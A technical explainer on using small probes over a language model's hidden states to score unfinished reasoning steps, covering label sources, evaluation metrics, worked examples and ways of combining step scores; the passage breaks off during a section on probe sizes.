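# Predicting whether a partial reasoning step is promising from a language model's hidden states

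## Hidden states, probes and partial reasoning

A hidden-state probe for reasoning is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, recorded while the model works through a problem, to estimate whether the work so far will lead to a correct answer. Researchers use these estimates to choose between lines of reasoning and to decide when to abandon or end one. The method needs access to the activations, so most experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models tested have roughly 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the problems come mostly from mathematics and logic, where final answers are easy to check.

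### Tokens and hidden states

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. On a mathematics problem, current models usually write out intermediate work before they answer. The reasoning text from one attempt is called the *trace*. Researchers divide a trace into *steps*, which they variously define as lines, sentences or paragraphs. A *prefix* is the problem together with the trace up to a given step. Because the draw is random, the same prefix can continue in many ways, and only some of them end in the right answer.

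To get from the current token to the next one, the model passes its calculation through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, and that vector is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. Llama 2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, so a trace of a thousand tokens leaves behind about 131 million numbers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of a single layer. If h is the incoming state, then

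u = h + Attention(h)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

Attention brings in information from the states of earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each adds its result to the existing vector, so a hidden state is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far.

Because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, the state at the 200th token depends only on tokens 1 to 200, and a probe applied there cannot pick up the final answer from later text. In principle, that single vector also preserves the entire prefix. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different input texts almost surely produce different states at the last token. Their proof treats the final state as a very smooth function of the model's parameters.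 For any two different texts, the parameter settings that produce the same state then form a set so thin that a random starting point misses it with probability one, and ordinary training does not move the parameters into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two texts with the same state.

Under the theorem, a state can identify its prefix and still be hard to decode, just as a checksum distinguishes a file from practically every other file without revealing its contents. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct the input text exactly, but their algorithm needs the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. The model computes a state from the prefix, so the state cannot contain information that the prefix lacks. But it may hold information in a more convenient form. The model has already processed the text,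 and a very simple formula may be able to extract some of the results from the vector.

Some evidence suggests that a model's hidden states can contain useful results that it does not write out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites activation patching experiments, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. Hidden states from a trace that ended in a wrong answer could still produce the right answer.

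### What a probe is, and what it proves

A *probe* is a small supervised predictor trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. To train the probe, a researcher collects many prefixes with known labels, such as whether the trace ended in a correct answer, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive cases and low for the negative ones. For Llama 2-7b, the researcher fits 4,097 numbers. The trained probe's p is the *step score* of the prefix. Geometrically, w is a direction in the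 space of hidden states, and the score rises as h moves along it.

If a probe predicts well on new examples, the states contain the information and a simple rule can extract it. This conclusion needs a control, because a probe may memorise its training data. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who randomise the labels, retrain the probe and measure how much of its performance remains. Linear probes tend to do better on this test than more complicated ones, which is a good reason to try them first.

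A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe after the model has been trained, and the procedure does not affect the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by altering the hidden state and observing what happens to the output.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) intervened on tiny models trained to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, their probe recovered nesting depth from the hidden states with a correlation of 0.67, yet deleting the corresponding directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the one bracket that needed matching cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with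 about one point for a randomly chosen position. However, further interventions indicated that the attention mechanism uses the deleted directions when it computes where to attend, so the separation between decodability and causal use is not complete.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver combines six given numbers to reach a target and backtracks from dead ends. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct better than chance from early in the trace, and their AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect ranking) reached about 0.94 by the end. Adding the probes' directions to the model's activations while it solved puzzles did not consistently improve its results, and neither did adding directions optimised for that purpose.

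This does not prove that the model does not use the signal. If the remaining numbers cannot make 425, shifting the hidden state towards "on the right track" will not change the arithmetic. The model could still use the signal elsewhere, for example when producing the token that marks a return to an earlier position.

Changing a model's activations along a direction found by a probe can sometimes change its output. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), adding a probe's "yes" direction to the activations flipped the model's answer to a question about sport, and its written reasoning then included the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, that direction represented a particular answer rather than correctness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results only as hypotheses about what a network does, which seems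 the right policy for any claim that a model "knows" its reasoning has gone wrong. Using a probe only to rank candidate solutions requires less caution, provided that the correlation holds on new problems.

### Why score an unfinished solution

Researchers want step scores because sampling many full solutions takes a lot of compute. One wrong step can spoil everything after it, and a common remedy is to sample many solutions to the same problem. *Majority voting* keeps the most common answer, while *best-of-N* scores each of N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods generate every solution in full, including those that went wrong early. Beam search instead keeps a few partial traces, extends each in several ways and keeps only the best extensions at each step. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) keeps five partial traces and samples five continuations of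 each, so 25 candidates need a score at every step.

The established tool for this job is a *process reward model*, a separate language model trained to score reasoning steps from their text. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, writes its output as

r_i = R(p, τ_1 … τ_(i−1), τ_i)

where p is now the problem, τ_i is the step under review and r_i is its reward. (An outcome reward model, by contrast, gives one score to the complete solution.) Depending on the training labels, r_i may stand for the correctness of the step itself or for the chance that it leads to a correct answer.

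Process reward models typically have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, according to Ni and colleagues. A reward model has to sit in memory alongside the generating model and process the text of every candidate. When the generating model also has 8 billion parameters, scoring its candidates can require about as much hardware as generating them. The probe that Ni and colleagues propose has fewer than 10 million parameters. A logistic probe is far smaller still and needs about four thousand multiplications per score, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs roughly seven billion for each token it processes. *HSRM* (2026) notes that the generating model has already computed the hidden states while writing, so scoring them requires no further pass through that model.

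A probe offers this saving only for the model whose hidden states it was trained on, whereas a process reward model can score text from any source.

### Measuring how good a score is

Suppose that a probe has scored five prefixes, and that the researcher then lets each trace run to its end.

| Prefix | Step score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | correct |
| B | 0.8 | incorrect |
| C | 0.7 | correct |
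| D | 0.4 | correct |
| E | 0.2 | incorrect |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Three correct and two incorrect cases make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect case. The probe ranks four of these pairs in the right order (A above B, A above E, C above E and D above E), so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

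*Precision-recall area* measures how well the score picks out one class. Precision is the share of selected cases that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that is selected. If we select cases from the top of the table down, looking for correct ones, precision is 1 out of 1 at A, 2 out of 3 at C and 3 out of 4 at D. The average, 0.81, is a standard estimate of the area. A random score would get about 0.6 in a large sample with this mix, because 60% of the cases are correct. Selecting from the bottom up to find incorrect cases gives 0.75, compared with a chance level of 0.4.

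Because this baseline varies between tasks, the area alone can be misleading. Ni and colleagues report the area for detecting incorrect steps. With one 8-billion-parameter model, random scoring gives an area of 0.061 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but 0.588 on a meeting-planning task where errors are common. An area of 0.6 would therefore be impressive on GSM8K but barely better than random on the meeting-planning task.

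*Expected calibration error* measures whether the scores make sense as probabilities, which neither of the previous measures does. To calculate it, we sort the cases into groups by score, compare each group's average score with its proportion of correct cases, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. A, B and C have an average score of 0.8 and are correct two times out of three, a gap of 0.13. D and E average 0.3 and are correct half the time, a gap of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.16. Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but raises the calibration error to 0.30 with the same two groups. This doesn't affect picking the best of several candidates, which requires only the order, but it does affect a rule such as "stop at 0.9", which requires 0.9 to mean roughly the same thing from one problem to the next.

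Some studies also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each score and its outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). It depends on both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. For the five prefixes it is 0.23, compared with 0.25 for a constant guess of 0.5.

### From finished statements to steps

The idea that a model's internals might forecast its success predates the current interest in long reasoning traces. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The team sampled 30 answers to each question and taught the model, through an extra output at the last token, to predict the share that were right. They named this prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new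 trivia questions the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86. The researchers also retrained the whole model along with the extra output, so P(IK) is an ancestor of the probe and not a probe in the strict sense. (The same study asked models outright whether a proposed answer was true, the approach that later work sets against probes.)

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" includes a side experiment that effectively scores partial solutions. It added part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem as a hint and measured P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer. P(IK) generally rose as the hint revealed more of the solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less. The training for P(IK) had included neither GSM8K problems nor partial solutions.

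Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. They tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model gave higher scores to the questions it got right, 0.463 against 0.408 for one and 0.477 against 0.409 for the other. The score therefore depended slightly on the model as well as the question.

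In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's hidden states, without changing the model itself. They used 6,084 short sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and always tested on a topic absent from training. With the best choice of layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b itself, with a few examples in the prompt, averaged about 54%. In a control of the kind Belinkov describes, the classifier fitted only 62.5% of its training data when the labels were shuffled, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so memorisation cannot account for most of the result. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, accuracy fell to 64% at best before they tuned the cut-off for classifying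 a sentence as true.

Azaria and Mitchell fed the model each sentence separately. They expected problems with longer text because activations change as a response goes on, so a late state may reflect both correct and incorrect statements. They suggested subtracting the earlier activations from the later ones to isolate the newest statement.

Since 2025, research has moved to the steps inside a trace. These are harder to judge than a standalone sentence such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", because a correct step can lead nowhere and the model can later repair a mistaken one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut long traces into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each chunk. With an 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems,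 but only 0.67 on a logic benchmark. When the probes were tested on the kind of problem they were trained on, calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Ni and colleagues score every step, whether or not it contains an answer.

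## What counts as promising, and where the training labels come from

A probe learns to reproduce its training labels, so the meaning of the score it gives a step depends on how researchers produced those labels. A label may indicate whether the step is correct, whether the next answer the model states is correct, or how likely the model is to succeed from that point.

### Three targets

*Step validity* is the correctness of the step itself, given what precedes it. *Next-answer correctness* concerns the next answer in the trace, which may be one of several that the model writes down before it finishes. The *continuation value* takes in every way the trace could go on. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define it as the probability that a continuation sampled from the prefix ends with a correct answer:

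V_t = E[Y | s_t]

Here s_t is the prefix up to step t, and Y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the continuations the model could produce. The value depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the text, so the same prefix may have a higher value for a stronger model.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, and writes that 17 × 4 is 64. This step is invalid and leads to the wrong answer, 404. But if the model usually checks the last digit, it will usually notice that 7 × 4 ends in 8 and correct the answer to 408, so the step's continuation value (the probability of reaching the correct answer from there) could easily be 0.9.

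Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, using each exactly once. The step 6 × 4 = 24 is correct arithmetic, but no combination of 24 with the leftover 1 and 3 gives 24. (The solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4).) The continuation value after this step is zero for a model that never backtracks, but otherwise depends on how often the model abandons the step and finds the solution.

Process reward models often misjudge solutions that recover from an error. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three existing reward models on two sets of solutions that reached the correct answer, one with no errors and one in which the model solving the problem made mistakes and then fixed them. The best reward model classified 98% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88% of the self-corrected ones. For the other two, the figures fell from 93% to 59% and from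 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data that covers failed solutions only up to the first error. Under their own labelling rules, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, turn this idea into a formula. If p_t is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step t, then

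p_t = p_(t−1) (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) β_t

where α_t is the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning and β_t is the chance that it repairs unsound reasoning. This quantity is closer to the continuation value than step validity is, but still different from it. A derivation can be free of errors and yet beyond the model's ability to finish.

A correct final answer does not guarantee valid steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked a sample of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A substantial share were reached through flawed steps, and that share was higher for harder problems. These flaws matter to someone who wants to rely on a proof, but the continuation value is the natural target for deciding which of several unfinished traces should get more compute.

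### Five sources of labels

The method that takes the least work is to let each trace finish, check its answer and label every step with the result. Each trace needs only one check, however many steps it has. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Hidden States as Early Signals*. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition, checked the answers with a rule-based program, and trained on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces. The drawback is that this method labels good steps in failed traces 0 and bad steps in successful traces 1.

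A more local label depends on whether the nearest intermediate answer is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues train probes to score the answers inside long reasoning traces. They split each trace into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contains a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracts any answer from each chunk and compares it with the reference answer. The researchers merge chunks without an answer into the closest chunk that has one. To train probes on earlier positions, they give each paragraph the label of the next answer.

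This method only requires an inexpensive model to read each trace once, and it separates a wrong first attempt from a correct second one. However, the label doesn't reflect what happens after that answer. In the multiplication example, a paragraph that leads to 404 gets a 0 even if the model that wrote the trace nearly always corrects itself. If a trace states only one answer, at the very end, every paragraph gets the final answer's label.

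Researchers can label step validity by asking a language model to judge each step. Ni and colleagues generated three traces for each of 10,800 mathematics problems. The judge was either DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, or the same model that had written the trace, and it received the question, the steps and the reference answer. Annotating about 32,000 traces cost $200. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human labels on 95% of steps from PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on mathematical reasoning, and on about 90% of 1,000 hand-labelled steps from question answering, planning and proofs.

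Model judges vary widely in accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had people check both the verdicts and the explanations of three models from 2024, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and o1 96%. A model that judges its own traces may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Even a perfect judge of validity would approve the step 6 × 4 = 24 whether or not it helps solve the problem.

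Rollouts measure the continuation value most directly. The researcher samples K continuations from a prefix and records the share that succeed. In *Beyond the First Error*, running eight rollouts for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or roughly 83 GPU-seconds per step. *SCAN* (2025), which proposes a way to clean up the labels, identifies the amount of computation and the label noise as the two main problems with rollouts.

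If the aim is only to find the first error, a binary search needs fewer rollouts than testing every prefix. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) tests a prefix near the middle of the trace and then searches whichever half contains the error. With K rollouts per prefix, a trace of M steps needs on the order of K × log M rollouts instead of K × M. For 64 steps and eight rollouts per prefix, that means about 48 rollouts instead of 512. The search works best when every prefix after a failed one also fails, but in the long traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied, a prefix with no successful rollouts could be followed by one with several.

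Many researchers convert the success rate into a yes-or-no label, counting a step as good if any rollout succeeds. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the consequence. If one rollout succeeds with probability r, then the chance of a positive label from N rollouts is

1 − (1 − r)^N

If the model succeeds from a prefix with probability r = 0.1, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 57% of the time. More than half of such prefixes would then get the same label as a prefix from which the model always succeeds. The label badly overestimates the continuation value, but it is defensible as a label for validity, because a step from which the model sometimes succeeds is more likely to be sound. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues required more of the eight rollouts to succeed, their reward models got worse at both finding errors and choosing answers.

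Rollout labels also depend on the model that completes the trace. Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with rollouts from two models, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Llama 3.1-8B. The labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions grew longer. When two labels differ, at least one is wrong if the target is validity, but some disagreement is expected if the target is continuation value, since the models have different abilities. A probe meant to predict a particular model's success therefore needs rollouts from that model.

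The labels also depend on how the rollouts are sampled. Subhnil and colleagues, who use rollouts to sort failed traces into types, generate one continuation in each batch by always taking the most probable token, and sample the rest at random. They stop every rollout at 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000, so a recovery that needs more than 4,096 tokens cannot count as a success.

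Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of labels by training 7-billion-parameter reward models on them. Although these models score text and not hidden states, the results show how much the target matters:

| Labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
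| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

F1 here combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. The ranking reverses when the task changes from finding errors to choosing among eight solutions, as we would expect if rollouts measure the chance of success and the other labels measure validity. But the differences in the last column are small, and simple majority voting did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. The team also tried keeping only solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of the data.

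The fifth method, *temporal-difference learning*, needs only the final label of each trace but does not copy it to every step. It trains the prediction at each state towards the prediction at the next one, and only the last prediction towards the actual result. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, train a small two-layer network this way, which they then use to look for individual neurons that carry the signal. Write V̂(s_t) for the probe's prediction after token t, and T for the number of tokens. The errors are

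δ_t = γV̂(s_t) − V̂(s_(t−1)) for t = 1, …, T

δ_(T+1) = Y − V̂(s_T)

and the loss is the expected sum of their squares:

L = E[δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_(T+1)²]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the target is the probability of success, while a smaller γ lowers the predictions for states far from the end.

Suppose γ is 1 and the probe predicts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 at three successive states of a trace that then fails. The temporal-difference errors are 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, and their squares add up to 0.26. If we copied the final label to each state instead, the squared errors would add up to 1.01, and training would push all three predictions towards zero. Xu and colleagues argue that training on the final result lets a probe rely on fixed features of the question, whereas the temporal-difference loss makes its predictions consistent from one step to the next.

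The justification is that the true continuation value equals the average of the values that may follow it. If the next step has an even chance of raising the value to 1 or lowering it to 0, the value now is 0.5. But minimising the loss as written would not recover the true values. They give a loss of 0.5² = 0.25, all from the jump at the next step. Predicting 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0 spreads the change over two smaller jumps and halves the loss to 0.125. The standard remedy is to treat the later prediction as a fixed target during each update, so that training adjusts only the earlier one. Even then, errors in later predictions can pass back to earlier ones.

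### A sign error under each scheme

Suppose a trace begins with a correct setup but then contains a sign error, and later steps build on that error and lead to a wrong answer, the only answer in the trace. A researcher samples eight rollouts from the prefix that ends just before the error, and six succeed. Of eight rollouts from the prefix that includes the error, none succeed. The labels for the two steps are as follows.

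| Source of label | Step before the error | Step with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Final label | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest stated answer | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate judge | 1 | 0 |
| Rollouts, share of successes | 0.75 | 0 |
| Rollouts, any success counts | 1 | 0 |
| Temporal difference (γ = 1) | Probe's next prediction | Probe's next prediction |

Only the success rates measure the size of the sign error's effect, an estimated drop of 0.75 in the chance of success. Xu and colleagues train a second kind of probe directly on changes in success rate between paragraphs, keeping only rises or falls larger than 0.3.

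With so few rollouts the estimates are rough. The standard error of a success rate p from K independent rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/K), so for the prefix before the error it is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

Halving the standard error would take 32 rollouts instead of eight. For the prefix after the mistake, all eight rollouts failed, so the same formula gives a standard error of zero. This is misleading, because a prefix with a continuation value of 0.3 would still produce eight failures in a row about 6% of the time.

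### Why copying the final label can work

Copying the final label to each step gives a very noisy but unbiased estimate of the continuation value, because a finished trace is in effect a single rollout from each of its own prefixes. The copied label can be 0 for a step from which the model usually succeeds, but a probe trains on thousands of traces. If the eight rollouts from before the sign error were ordinary training traces, their shared prefix would appear six times with the label 1 and twice with the label 0.

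The usual training loss for a predicted probability c is

−[Y log c + (1 − Y) log(1 − c)]

If Y is 1 with probability q, the average loss from predicting c is −[q log c + (1 − q) log(1 − c)]. Its derivative with respect to c is zero when c = q, so the best prediction for our prefix is 0.75. Exact prefixes rarely repeat in real data, but a probe can still average over different prefixes because it gives similar scores to similar hidden states.

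Subhnil and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1. Let h_(1:t) be the hidden states that the probe reads up to step t. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the probe, training on copied final labels leads to

g*(h_(1:t)) = E_Q[Y | h_(1:t)] = E_Q[V_t | h_(1:t)]

The best possible probe therefore outputs the average continuation value of all the prefixes that share those hidden states. Here Q is the distribution of the training data, in which each trace appears once per step. The second equality holds because the hidden states contain no information beyond what is in the prefix.

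The output equals the continuation value of the prefix only if the hidden states retain everything in the prefix that is relevant to success. Subhnil and colleagues call this condition *representation sufficiency* and do not test it. The uniqueness theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues largely satisfies it in principle, but a small probe cannot decode everything that a state preserves. The states in this experiment came from two layers at one token per step, and because of an indexing problem that token often preceded the end of the step. For the last step of a trace, the token fell in an earlier step about half the time, so the probe missed some of the most recent text.

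A well-calibrated probe can give the same score to prefixes with very different prospects, as long as the average is right. For example, a probe that always outputs the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between traces. The final-label probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained had a calibration error at the end of a trace of 0.014 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.024 for an 8-billion-parameter one, but this does not by itself show that the probe can distinguish promising prefixes from unpromising ones.

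Long traces also carry extra weight, because a trace with 40 steps supplies 40 training examples. This can distort the probe's scores unless the probe can identify each prefix exactly. For example, a probe might be unable to distinguish the steps of a successful ten-step trace from those of a failed 40-step trace. Only ten of the 50 examples have the label 1, so the best score it can give each step is 0.2, even though half of the traces succeed. Failed traces tend to be longer. On one competition problem, Liang and colleagues found that incorrect traces averaged 42,500 tokens, compared with 35,300 for correct ones.

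To keep the more numerous negative steps from dominating training, Liang and colleagues multiply the loss on steps from correct traces by α, the ratio of negative to positive steps in the training data. Where the training labels are positive with frequency q, the best output becomes αq / (αq + 1 − q) instead of q. With α = 1.2, a frequency of 0.5 produces a score of about 0.55. The order of the scores stays the same, so the change matters only for rules with a fixed cut-off.

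All the steps of a trace also share one final result, so copying it to 40 steps gives 40 labels but only one independent outcome. Rollouts provide new outcomes at each prefix, but a probe trained on them can still predict poorly. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on rollout success rates from failed traces that had been recoverable at the start. For the 4-billion-parameter model, its predictions differed from the measured rates by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.104 for predicting zero every time. Always predicting zero is hard to beat on average absolute error when many of the measured rates are zero. Even so, the rollout labels, which take more compute to produce, did not yield a reliable estimate of the continuation value at each step.

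## From activations to a score

Once the labels exist, a researcher has to choose which hidden states to give the probe, how to convert them into a score for each step, and how to combine the step scores into one score for the whole trace.

### Reading the trace

Software first cuts the trace into steps. Ni and colleagues instruct the generating model to write each step on its own line. They cannot control the model's native reasoning format this way, so there they count every sentence as a step. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for choosing among finished solutions, cuts at blank lines instead. Short steps give more chances to drop a bad trace, but many, such as "Let me check that," contain nothing to judge. With long steps, a model can build on an error for several sentences before the next score.

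The simplest option is to read the hidden state of the step's last token, which requires saving only one vector per step. But if the software picks the wrong token, as it often did in the experiment by Subhnil and colleagues, the score may not reflect the end of the step. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a step is less sensitive to this mistake. However, in a 50-token step, the state at one wrong digit makes up only 2% of the average, although later tokens may also carry signs of the error.

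To find out which tokens matter, Ni and colleagues replaced each token's input to their probe with the average over the whole response and measured how much the step's score changed. The last token had the largest effect in about 40% of steps and the first token in 12.5%. A full stop was the most influential token in about 27% of steps, and the word "Wait" in about 2.5%. The last token is therefore a good default, although another token has more influence in most steps.

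Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) studied positions more systematically in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*. Their verifier, LiLaVe, scores finished answers rather than steps. They recorded the states of Llama 3.1 8B at the first 32 and last 32 tokens of each answer, in five of the model's 32 layers, ranging from about the middle to the last. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 320 combinations of token position and layer to predict whether the final answer was correct. States near the end predicted best, most clearly on simple linear equations. Classifiers trained on states at the first few tokens also beat chance, especially on MATH, although the model had written almost nothing by then. No layer stood out, so the choice of token matters more than the choice of layer, at least in the upper half of this model.

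Researchers who try many layers and report the best one should choose it on different data from the data they use for the reported score, since with 32 layers a few will look good by luck.

AUROC also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Piotrowski and colleagues trained classifiers on GSM8K answers sampled at temperature 0. On new answers, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.74 at temperature 0 and 0.87 at temperature 1.1, perhaps because more random sampling produces more obvious mistakes. On linear equations, AUROC instead fell from 0.93 to 0.89 as temperature rose. A difference of 0.1 between two studies may therefore be due to temperature rather than to their probes.

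Probes can also use internal signals other than hidden states. Ni and colleagues tried one that reads attention weights over the five preceding tokens and the model's scores for its top next-token candidates. Averaged over eight datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting incorrect steps was 0.56 with these inputs, 0.60 with hidden states, and 0.28 for random scores. For both probes, the model that generated the steps had also labelled them.

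### Standardising the numbers

The numbers in a hidden state can have very different ranges, so researchers often *standardise* them first. They subtract each number's average over the training data and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 3 and 40. If the first averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the standardised values are 2 and −1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.2, a logistic probe then computes

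0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) − 0.2 = 0.8

and the step score is sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69.

Xu and colleagues standardise differently for the probe that predicts changes in the success rate. They use each number's average and standard deviation over the response, then average the results within each paragraph. This removes anything that stays constant throughout a response, including features that reflect the question and not the reasoning, but it also removes information about whether one response is better than another. With a linear probe, the totals would average out to the same constant over the tokens of every response, good or bad. Their probe is not linear, so this does not apply to it exactly. The method also needs the complete response, so scoring a trace in progress would require taking these statistics from the text so far or from training data.

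### Combining step scores

Suppose that three traces have each reached their fourth step.

| Trace | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69, 0.80, 0.25, 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.65, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

B ranks first by minimum score, C by mean score and A by latest score. The appropriate rule depends on what the probe learned to predict.

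If the score estimates step validity, the minimum across steps is a natural choice, because one invalid step invalidates a proof. Ni and colleagues, whose labels mark validity, use it for best-of-N. However, the minimum stays low after an error even if the model later repairs it, as it may have done in trace A. It also penalizes long traces, because they have more steps that could receive a spuriously low score.

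If the score estimates the continuation value, the latest score is the natural choice because it already reflects everything written so far. With a perfect probe, earlier scores would add nothing. Ni and colleagues also rank beam search candidates by the latest score, even though their probe estimates validity. If a trace stays in the beam after a bad step, the next round's ranking therefore does not directly penalize it for that step.

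Real probes are noisy, and averaging their scores reduces the noise. Yu and colleagues use the mean of the step scores to choose among finished traces. But during generation, a running mean reacts slowly. If the first 39 steps average 0.9 and the 40th scores 0.1, the mean only falls to 0.88.

### Predictors in order of size

Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, has 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A logistic probe for it needs one weight for each number and one constant, for a total of 2,561 parameters.

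An even simpler method stores the average hidden state of successful traces, μ₊, and that of failed traces, μ₋, and checks which of the two a new state is closer to. This takes 5,120 stored numbers and no training beyond computing the averages. It turns out to be a linear probe as well, since the difference between the squared distances is

‖h − μ₋‖² − ‖h − μ₊‖² = 2(μ₊ − μ₋)·h + ‖μ₋‖² − ‖μ₊‖²

The weights here come from the difference between the averages. Logistic regression fits them more freely and can, for example, give less weight to two numbers that always rise and fall together. The stored averages may still be safer when there are few labelled traces, because they are less prone to overfitting.

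LiLaVe uses *gradient-boosted decision trees*. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single numbers, such as whether the 1,207th entry of the hidden state exceeds 0.4. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Trees can capture interactions that a linear probe misses, such as when one number matters only if another is high. They need no standardising, because each test depends only on the order of the values. Piotrowski and colleagues use 30 trees and give the maximum depth as 5 in one place and 10 in another. Even at depth 10, scoring a state takes at most 300 tests.

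The trees receive one hidden state along with its layer and token position, so a single classifier can handle every location. For each answer, LiLaVe scores 80 states (five layers at each of the last 16 tokens) and averages the results. Piotrowski and colleagues also tried the minimum and the maximum, but the average worked best.

A two-layer network first computes a set of intermediate values, called hidden units, and then combines them into a score. With 2,560 inputs and 512 hidden units, the number of parameters is

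2,560 × 512 + 512 + 512 + 1 = 1,311,745

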